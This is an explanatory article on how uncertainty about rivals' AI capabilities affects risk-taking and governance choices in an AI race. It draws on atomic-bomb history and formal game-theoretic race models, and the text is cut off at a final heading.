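# Uncertainty about rivals' capabilities in international AI competition and the choice of governance regime

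## What rivals in an AI race do and do not know about each other

In a technology race, competitors try to be the first to build something that would give its owner a large advantage over everyone else. States and companies compete in this way over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the United States and China as the main racers. Each competitor has to decide how much care to give up for speed, without knowing exactly how far its rivals have come. Governments faced the same difficulty during the Second World War, when the United States and Britain set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did.

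In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be developing an atomic bomb. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, the letter helped to start the American effort, though Einstein never worked on the bomb himself. He came to regret the letter, which he had signed out of fear of a German bomb that was never built. He told Newsweek that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, dates the remark to 1947 and gives the same condition but a different ending, that he would never have lifted a finger.

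The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. That June Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence to go on. He assumed that German physicists were as able and as well informed as his own colleagues, and they did know of the same possibilities. But he could not see that, at about that time, the Germans judged a bomb too large an effort for the war and stopped treating it as a priority.

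By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final, because the Germans could have had a bomb project that intelligence had missed. Samuel Goudsmit, whose team searched German laboratories behind the advancing troops, reached the same conclusion as the British in November 1944. Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the spring of 1945.

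Unlike the Allies, who overrated their rival and hurried, the Germans underrated theirs and did not hurry. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten German physicists in British captivity who believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. According to TIME, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away".

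Better knowledge of the rival, when it came, changed less than Einstein's remark might suggest. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Rotblat recalls asking to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it became evident, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. By Wellerstein's account, no other scientist there did so. Rotblat's colleagues told him they were staying because they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, hoped for a quick end to the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. News about a rival can remove only the motives that came from the rivalry, and by then the scientists had other reasons to continue.

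### Five kinds of uncertainty

Compton, Groves and Rotblat differed in what they were unsure about. A competitor in an AI race may be uncertain about at least five things, and learning about one may not reduce its uncertainty about the others.

A rival in an AI race may not know its own capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early formal model of an AI race, remarks that research groups knew their own resources well enough but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it, so they did not know their own ability to build it. Companies today know more because they have working systems to examine, but measurement is still rough. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In January 2026, the upper bound of its estimate for Anthropic's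 Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure, even after METR had improved the test.

A rival's capability is harder still to judge because companies use models that they have not released. A Chinese laboratory can try an American company's newest product on the day it appears, but not the internal model that the company's engineers have been using for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this gap with two competing firms, each of which sees the other's advances only after a fixed delay. A race also tends to widen the gap, since it gives everyone a reason for secrecy.

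Knowing a rival's capabilities does not reveal its intentions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. A rival that knew every test score of every DeepMind model would still have to decide whether to believe him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, represent this doubt as a probability that the other firm is of a type that never stops, whatever anyone else does.

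Rivals also do not know how the technology itself will develop. If two laboratories have the same chips and equally good staff, one may still happen to find a better training method first, and neither could have learned this in advance by spying on the other. The danger is uncertain in the same way. *Racing to Ruin* treats disaster as if it strikes when the leading firm crosses a threshold whose position nobody knows.

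Finally, a competitor may not know whether its rival has stopped. If a company announces a halt to the training of larger models, its rival will see no new release for the next few months, but it would see the same if the company were training in secret. The time between secret activity like this and its discovery is called the detection lag. Doubt about stopping differs from doubt about intentions, because a company may sincerely intend to stop, and even do so, while its rival carries on for lack of evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with Hassabis that a general pause would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

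Better tests would help a company understand its own capabilities, and disclosure or espionage would help it understand its rivals'. None of these would show what a rival will do next year, and competitors could not learn at what point a technology becomes dangerous just by sharing what they know.

### The terms of a race

Formal models of races deal mostly with uncertainty about capability, and they share a few terms. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Capability is what a state brings to the race, such as its wealth. The more capable state is the leader, and the other is the laggard. Each state then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without causing a disaster for everybody if that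 state builds it first.

A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. This relationship is called the safety-performance trade-off. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.0 and a laggard has 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, its performance is 0.1. The laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level of 0.6, which gives a performance of 0.2, but if the laggard wins at that level, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Real projects don't trade caution for speed at such an exact rate, but a company that skips a month of testing does gain a month.

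How much risk a competitor will take depends on how badly it wants to keep its rival from winning. Enmity measures this on a scale where a state's own safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity, so a state with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a state with an enmity of 1 considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A state with an enmity of 0.9 would rather win with an 85 percent chance of disaster than see its rival win safely. With an enmity of 0.2, it would accept at most a 20 percent chance of disaster to win in its rival's place.

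Armstrong and colleagues distinguished three states of knowledge, which later work has kept:

- Unknown information: no competitor knows its own capability or its rival's.
- Private information: each competitor knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- Public information: every competitor knows every capability, and knows that the others know.

In the models, competitors still know the range within which capabilities fall even when information is unknown or private. Public information requires capabilities to be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. A public demonstration can achieve this. If American intelligence instead secretly obtained the test results of an unreleased Chinese model, the United States would know its rival's capability, but that capability would not be common knowledge,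 because China would go on behaving as though the United States did not know.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager regard private information as the closest of the three cases to real races, and unknown information as a lower limit, because a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology it is pursuing. AI today seems to lie between private and public information, because rivals can test each other's released models but not their internal ones.

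The models' main tool for working out how competitors act on what they know is the equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each competitor, such that none could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues describe how a race might reach one. A team reduces its safety slightly, the others reduce theirs in response, and this continues until no team gains by reducing safety further. When capabilities are private, each competitor's choice is a plan for how much safety it would take at each capability it might turn out to have.

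In equilibrium, all the competitors may be worse off than if they had all held back, even though holding back alone would not have helped any of them. A race can also have more than one equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, full-speed racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

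### States and companies as competitors

The competitors are development teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, states in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's, and two profit-maximizing firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. In practice, companies do most of the AI development, and states compete largely through them.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes that their results may also hold for competition between the United States and China. A model of firms applies to states if each state gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, would suffer from the same disaster, and can control how fast its side moves. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits states better than firms in one respect, because they study when competitors would slow down without a government to make them, and no government has authority over both the United States and China. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International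 governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the law constrains firms in a way it does not constrain states, and that even governments far behind in the technology can fine a multinational billions of dollars.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits competition between states less closely in other respects. Its firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. A government might also count the harm to its citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who weigh such losses would find restraint easier to sustain. Fear for national security makes restraint harder because it raises enmity. A state is also not a single player, since several American companies race one another. A government may know little about its own firms' internal models, so it can be unsure of its country's capability even when the company that built the model is not.

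### The forms of governance

A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions or standing threats that people use to restrain a technology. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager sort the possible regimes by who enforces them and by whether they apply to the development of AI, its spread or its use. The first six entries below come from their scheme. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, includes emergency response as one of its models, and Fudenberg and Koh cite two recent proposals for deterrence.

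- Professional norms: researchers and companies agree on good practice and shun those who break it, as biologists did for recombinant DNA after the Asilomar conference of 1975.
- National standards: each government sets binding rules for AI on its own territory, and like-minded governments may align theirs.
- Non-proliferation: the states that have the technology keep it from others, for instance through export controls.
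- National verification: states accept limits on development, and each enforces them at home and retaliates against those that do not.
- International verification: an agency with the power to inspect checks that every state keeps to the limits.
- International monopoly: a single body develops the most advanced systems, and nobody else does.
- Incident channels and emergency response: governments warn one another of accidents and prepare to deal with them together.
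- Deterrence: each state threatens to sabotage or destroy its rival's data centers if the rival goes too far.

What rivals know about each other affects which of these regimes they would accept, as well as which would work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. A state that cannot tell whether it would win or lose an AI race has reason to want a regime that limits the race and protects the loser. Once it grows confident of winning, it may want fewer limits, or only those that keep others out. Choosing a regime therefore requires understanding how information about capabilities affects a competitor's incentives to cut safety, to show or hide its progress, and to stop, as well as how little rivals can reliably find out about each other.

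## How unknown, private and public capabilities change the risk

Competitors in a race can be in more danger when they know more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues drew this conclusion from a simple model in 2013 and called it "the curse of too much information". The two-competitor case needs little more than algebra, and working through it shows where the conclusion comes from and when it fails.

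### The rules of the race

A competitor with capability x and safety level s has performance x − s. Each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. The competitor with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead, although later models include luck. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. As before, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

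The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Giving up all safety adds at most 1 to a competitor's performance. If μ is 10, the two competitors' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so the weaker one cannot catch up even by giving up all safety. If μ is 0.1, their capabilities barely differ, and the less careful competitor nearly always wins.

A competitor that cuts its safety slightly wins some races it would otherwise have narrowly lost. If both competitors choose about the same safety level s, each extra win raises its payoff from (1 − η)s to s, a gain of ηs. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss balance. What competitors know changes this balance because it changes how often they expect to win and how many rivals they could overtake.

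### Unknown capabilities

If neither competitor knows its own capability or its rival's, they have no reason to choose different values of s. Both therefore choose the same s, and each expects to win half the time.

Suppose one of them cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/μ, which is the chance that its rival was ahead by less than 0.01. The gain is therefore 0.01 × ηs/μ. The loss is 0.01 × 1/2, because the competitor would have won half of the races anyway. The two are equal when

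s = μ/(2η).

Suppose enmity is 0.9. If μ is 1, both choose a safety level of 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the probability of disaster is 0.44. If μ is 2, the formula gives 1.11, above the maximum, so both choose full safety and there is no disaster.

### Private capabilities

A competitor that knows its own capability but not its rival's can choose its safety level accordingly. In equilibrium, it chooses

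s = x/(1 + η).

To check this, suppose the rival follows the same rule. Performance is then ηx/(1 + η), which rises with capability, so the more capable competitor always wins. A competitor with capability x wins with probability x/μ, so a cut of 0.01 lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × x/μ. The same cut lets it overtake rivals whose capability is higher by up to 0.01 × (1 + η)/η, which raises its chance of winning by 0.01 × (1 + η)/(ημ). Each extra victory is worth ηs, so the gain is 0.01 × (1 + η)s/μ. Gain and loss are equal when (1 + η)s = x, which is the rule above.

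Private information makes weak competitors reckless. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1, a competitor whose capability is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.11. It wins only a fifth of its races, so it would seldom benefit from being careful, and its best hope is to overtake a slightly stronger rival. Its low safety level does no harm if the rival is strong, because the rival then wins and the rival's higher safety level applies. The danger comes when both are weak, because whichever one wins will have chosen a low safety level.

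Strong competitors aren't careful enough to make up for this. A competitor with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.53, slightly less than the 0.56 it would have chosen in ignorance. It expects to win nearly every race, so safety is worth more to it than to anyone else. But its rivals' performances are also closer together than they would be in ignorance, because stronger rivals use part of their advantage for safety. Adding 0.01 to its safety level would therefore let about 2 percent of possible rivals overtake it, instead of about 1 percent in ignorance. For any enmity up to 1, the highest safety level in the private case, μ/(1 + η), is never above the μ/(2η) that everyone chooses in ignorance, so private information is never safer than no information in this model.

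### Public capabilities

In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the laggard 0.8. If both knew these figures and the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the laggard could win with a safety level slightly below 0.7. That would give it almost a 70 percent chance of a safe victory, which is worth far more than the 0.09 it would get from letting the leader win. The leader would then have to become less careful too.

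This undercutting ends when the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below s minus the gap in capability, and winning at that level is worth s − gap. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal when the leader's safety level is

s = gap/η.

In the example, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The leader still wins, but the probability of disaster is 0.78. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety. If there is no gap, both competitors abandon safety completely and disaster is certain.

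Public information thus makes competitors reckless when they are close in capability, whether both are strong or both are weak. The table shows the probability of disaster for three pairs of competitors, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.9.

| Leader and laggard | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 (strong, close) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 and 0.3 (far apart) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
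| 0.3 and 0.1 (both weak) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The strong, closely matched pair would be much better off if neither side found out how capable the other was. The pair with a wide gap in capability benefits from knowing, because the laggard sees that catching up is not worth the danger and the leader sees that it can take its time.

### Which kind of information is more dangerous

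Nobody choosing a policy in advance knows which pair will turn up, so Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all possible capabilities. For two competitors, the averages are:

- Unknown: 1 − μ/(2η), falling to 0 once μ reaches 2η.
- Private: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) as long as μ is below 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) from there on.
- Public: 1 − μ/(3η) as long as μ is below η, and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) from there on.

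The private formula follows from the fact that the stronger of two competitors has an average capability of two thirds of μ. The public formula comes from averaging the leader's safety level over all possible gaps, of which small ones are the most common. With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Maximum capability μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
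| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Risk is lowest in every row when capabilities are unknown. Public information is safer than private information when μ is small, but private information becomes safer as μ grows. A disaster under private information requires a weak winner, so both competitors must be weak. If μ doubles, each is half as likely to fall below any given capability, so the chance that both do falls to a quarter. A disaster under public information only requires the competitors to be close in capability, and doubling μ roughly halves the chance of that.

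Setting the two averages equal shows where the order changes. When μ is at least 1 + η, public information is the more dangerous if

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η).

At an enmity of 0.5, the turning point is a μ of 1.67. At an enmity of 0.9, it falls below 1 + η, so the other formula for private information applies. The risks under private and public information are then equal at a μ of about 1.44, where both are about 0.49. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a similar condition with (1 + η)³ in place of (1 + η)². Their version would put the turning point at 2.84 for an enmity of 0.9, which cannot be right because public information is already more dangerous than private information at a μ of 2.

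Low enmity favors public information. When competitors care less about who wins, a laggard stops trying to overtake even when it is only slightly behind, but this reduces the risk only if the laggard knows how far behind it is. At the maximum enmity of 1, private information is at least as safe as public information for every value of μ.

### More than two competitors

With n competitors, the safety level is μ/(ηn) when capabilities are unknown and x/(ηn − η + 1) when they are private. When they are public, it is still gap/η, where the gap is between the top two competitors. Armstrong and colleagues found that every additional competitor increases the danger in the unknown and public cases. When capabilities are unknown, a competitor who expects to win a fifth of the time has less reason to be careful than one who expects to win half the time. When they are public, the danger rises because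 the top two are usually closer together if there are more competitors. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1, going from two competitors to five raises the risk from 0.44 to 0.78 when capabilities are unknown and from 0.63 to 0.81 when they are public.

Private information is different because adding competitors has two opposing effects. Each competitor takes less care at any given capability, but the winner is more likely to be highly capable. When μ is 1, the first effect is larger, and the risk rises from 0.65 to 0.82. When μ is 8, the second is larger, and the risk falls from about 0.02 to 0.01. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge. They remarked that dividing a team would help only in special cases, and only if its members could somehow be made to forget one another's capabilities.

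### Information as a hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call their result a special case of an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that Thomas Schelling had already pointed out in 1960 that information can have a negative value in strategic interactions. Someone deciding alone can always ignore a useless fact, but a competitor that learns it is only slightly ahead in a race cannot safely do so, because it has to expect its rival to act on the same fact.

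The abstract of the 2013 paper states that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, which is a stronger conclusion than the formulas support. Moving from no information to some information always increases the risk or leaves it at zero, but moving from private to public information can raise or lower it, as the paper later explains. The paper therefore recommends encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it to themselves when either is high.

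Companies already know how capable their own models are, so in practice the policy choice is between keeping that information private and making it public. The argument for secrecy depends on the values of μ and η, which no one has measured for AI. In a summary of their own work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, although the model predicts that close and visible rivals would abandon it. They suggest that uncertainty about how the technology will develop makes cutting corners less tempting, and they warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

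Information about capabilities also tends to include information about their dangers, whereas everyone in the model already understands the danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning, while its competitor decides whether to bring forward its next training run. A secrecy rule that prevented the competitor from speeding up could also keep it from learning about the danger.

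### If competitors can change and respond

In the model, capabilities are fixed before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. If a race lasts for years, a laggard that learns its position can buy more chips, hire more people or copy the leader's methods. This would narrow the gap, which reduces safety under public information, so public information would be more dangerous than it is in the model. It could also be less dangerous, if a laggard saw how far behind it was and spent its money on something else.

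The benefit of public information depends on distant laggards giving up, which people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which online participants played companies in two-player races and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. They could see each other's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. This behaviour fits the model when the gap is small, but not when the laggard has little hope of winning. The experiment only partly tests the model, because it varied a private risk of setback, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides.

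The model also gives each competitor only one decision, so neither can reward the other's restraint or punish racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment and found that secrecy has the opposite effect. At intermediate levels of danger, each firm can keep to a safe pace because it expects the other to start racing if it sees the first speed up. If new capabilities stay hidden until a model's release, a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. When that delay is long enough, neither firm has enough reason to keep to the safe pace.

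The two results are compatible because competitors use the information differently. In the 2013 model, a competitor learns how strong its rival is and can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it learns what its rival has been doing and can make its own restraint depend on that. An argument for keeping capabilities secret is therefore weakest where competitors are trying to restrain each other, because secrecy would also hide a breach.

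### If disaster does not strike everyone alike

A disaster is worth 0 to both competitors, so it harms them equally. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the disaster need not destroy the world. A smaller accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every company with nothing.

The case for public over private information gets stronger as the potential disaster gets worse, because enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, a competitor loses 0.9 if its rival wins safely and 1 if there is a disaster. If the disaster were ten times as bad and nothing else changed, the rival's victory would be only 9 percent as bad as the disaster, so the enmity would be 0.09. With μ at 1, the risk would then fall to 0 when capabilities are unknown, 0.09 when they are public and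 0.39 when they are private. Private information remains riskier than public information because weak competitors that do not know their position continue to take large risks, while nearly all leaders that can see theirs become careful.

This assumes that competitors respond to the size of the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which they race however large it is, because the catastrophe harms winner and loser alike and a developer can't escape it by letting someone else deploy first. In the 2013 model, holding back has some value because a competitor that wins can make disaster less likely by being cautious. How much the size of a catastrophe deters competitors depends on whether they believe their own restraint would prevent it.

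Competitors may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies might fear one more than autocracies do. They show that when states differ in this way, the less cautious state cuts its safety, and the more cautious one responds by choosing less safety than it would against a rival like itself. This happens whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. A state that knew its rival's capability exactly could still misjudge how much risk the rival was willing to take.

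A related assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's tests add to the danger. When capabilities are unknown, enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1, counting both competitors' safety levels equally raises the risk from 0.44 to 0.69. Half of the benefit of a competitor's caution now comes in races that its rival wins, and the competitor places little value on those races. The paper's simulations and formulas show that risk also rises when capabilities are private or public.

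### If competitors can bargain

The two sides in the 2013 model cannot make a deal, although both would often want one. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, an enmity of 0.9 and public information, the leader's expected payoff is 0.22 and the laggard's is 0.02. If the leader could choose full safety without the laggard overtaking it, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.1.

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which every company promises to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Suppose that both companies consider such a donation half as bad as a disaster, and that they pledge 87.5 percent of the winner's profits. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing as much as a fall in enmity from 0.9 to 0.2 would. The lower figure equals the gap in capability, so the leader can choose full safety. The risk of disaster then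 falls from 0.78 to 0, which raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.56, even though it gives away most of its profits, and the laggard's to 0.45.

Bova and colleagues find that public capabilities often make agreement easier, since companies can see how dangerous their race is and pledge no more than they need to. This contradicts the veil-of-ignorance argument that competitors should find it easiest to agree before they know who is ahead. High enmity shifts the advantage somewhat toward agreeing before capabilities are known. A leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity has no reason to sign after learning its position, because its lead already allows it to act with full safety. Public information therefore helps bargaining most between close rivals, who also face the most danger from that information when they cannot bargain.

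Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. But knowing a rival's capabilities does not guarantee that the rival will keep a promise. For example, Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a large enough windfall might gain the power to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay.

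## When a small lead decides the race

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add this to the model through a number m, which they call decisiveness. A competitor's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its own performance minus its rival's. If m is 0, every race is a coin toss. As m grows, the formula approaches the old rule that the higher performance always wins. A competitor can gain a lead of 0.1 over an equal by giving up 10 percentage points of safety. That lead wins about 52 percent of races when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50.

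Low decisiveness (m) suits a new technology, where nobody knows which approach will work and extra effort may be wasted. High decisiveness suits an improved version of something that already exists, because money and staff produce progress more reliably. Decisiveness describes only how a lead affects the chance of winning, not how much a competitor minds losing, which is enmity.

### How luck changes the risk

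Luck makes the biggest difference to evenly matched rivals who know that they are evenly matched. If the winner is certain, such rivals abandon safety completely. With luck, a competitor that cuts its safety by 0.01 from a tie raises its chance of winning by only 0.01 × m/4, which is the slope of the formula at a lead of zero. Each extra win is worth ηs, as before, so the gain is 0.01 × mηs/4. The loss is still 0.01 × 1/2, so the two are equal when

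s = 2/(mη).

With an enmity of 0.9, both competitors choose a safety level of 0.44 if m is 5. If m is about 2.2 or less, they choose full safety, because cutting corners adds too little to the chance of winning to justify the danger.

The same reasoning applies to the leader with a capability of 1.0 and the laggard with 0.8. The table shows what they choose under public information and an enmity of 0.9.

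| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Certain winner | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The risk is slightly lower when the winner is certain than when m is 50, partly because the laggard, which takes the least care, never wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness unless it is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a race with a certain winner is riskier than one that is close to a coin toss. Their simulations show the risk rising steeply between these extremes, then falling slightly once m passes about 20, as it does in the table.

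They also prove that unknown information is never riskier than private information, whatever the value of m. Whether public or private information is safer does depend on m. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. At that value of m, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of races. As m rises further, the gap between the two risks eventually shrinks, and they are almost equal again when the winner is certain.

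The "curse of too much information" therefore applies only to fairly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when it stops weak laggards from taking risks, and that secrecy becomes safer toward the end. However, the turning point of 6 was found for one pair of values for μ and enmity, and nobody has measured m for AI.

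When luck matters more, safety improves more under public information because the competitors perform almost equally well. A leader that can see its rival's capability stays only slightly ahead and uses the rest of its advantage to improve safety. A small change in performance has the most effect on who wins when the two performances are this close. If m falls, that effect shrinks at once, and both competitors can be much safer.

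Under private information, the two performances are usually further apart, so a slightly lower m hardly changes anyone's chance of winning or choice of safety. Luck also does some harm here, because it sometimes lets a weak and careless competitor beat a strong rival and deploy an unsafe technology.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same kind of contest to ask when a state would pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every economically relevant field. Each state can either pause, which is fully safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If two states are equally capable, one that races while the other pauses has a lead of 0.15. It wins 82 percent of the time if m is 10, but only 68 percent if m is 5. Roussel and colleagues find that this uncertainty makes pausing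 rational under a wider range of conditions. They interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret it as luck in research.

### Enmity and the loser's tests

For evenly matched rivals, safety depends on m multiplied by enmity, so even mild rivalry can be dangerous in a decisive race. If m is 5, both competitors choose full safety when enmity is 0.4 or lower. If m is 20, an enmity of 0.2 lowers their safety to 0.5. Simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues show the same pattern for public information in general, with risk approaching its maximum in highly decisive races while enmity is still low.

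Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give its owner a large advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They would not expect even bitter rivals to take many risks to build a new fighter jet first, because losing that race would do them little harm.

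Luck in the race reduces the risk of disaster less if the loser's tests are dangerous too. Suppose that m is 2, enmity is 0.9, and two evenly matched rivals know each other's capability. If only the winner can cause a disaster, both choose full safety. If both competitors' safety levels count equally, each chooses a safety level of only 0.61, and the risk rises from 0 to 0.39. As in races whose winner is certain, a competitor has little reason to make its rival's victory safer.

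When capabilities are private, dangerous tests by the loser also change which competitors take the most risk. Weak competitors become more careful if enmity is below its maximum, because their safety now matters to them even when they lose. Moderately strong competitors, who win more often than weak ones, then take the most risk.

### The atomic bomb project

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive as it went on. At the start, physicists did not know how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, traces their estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated a pound or two. The British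 MAUD report of July 1941 put the amount needed for a bomb at 10 kilograms.

Perrin's figure was almost a thousand times too high. Frisch and Peierls's was too low. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* gives their estimate as about 600 grams and the modern value as about 46 kilograms. The MAUD figure was still low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although Ord notes that less would have worked. Cost estimates remained much less accurate. The MAUD report priced a plant for making ten bombs a year at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

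According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness was low in 1939 and 1940, when nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and much higher by 1942. They find that behavior changed accordingly. Scientists stopped publishing, American spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944, and the first test explosion went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

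Ord describes a less orderly change in what the scientists published. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its work on the chain reaction, although the physicist Leo Szilard had asked it not to. In the United States, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite, which would have been useful for building reactors. In 1940 he also persuaded Louis Turner to hold back a letter on how to make what was later named plutonium. But that same year another American team published its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. After discovering plutonium itself, Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to Inference (2021), the journal's readers did not see the details until after the war.

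The move to secrecy fits the theory, but enmity could explain much of it. Szilard had kept the idea of a chain reaction secret since the 1930s, long before anyone knew whether a bomb was feasible, because he feared what Germany might do with it. War broke out in September 1939, so enmity and decisiveness rose together, and we cannot separate their effects using this case alone.

The evidence that the scientists became less careful is weaker still. Publishing is not the same as caution in the model's sense, and the open publication of fission research may have made the world more dangerous by alerting Germany. Before the first test, in July 1945, the physicists had calculated that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, although some still worried. Germany had already surrendered by then. The bomb project is better evidence that competitors spend more and publish less as they get closer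 to success than that they give up safety.

One competitor's success can also reduce uncertainty for the others. Ord compares the early race for the atomic bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. Governments hesitated to commit huge sums because the bomb might have turned out to be impossible or decades away. Hiroshima showed that it could be built, and the Soviet Union immediately enlarged its own program.

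### The size of the gap

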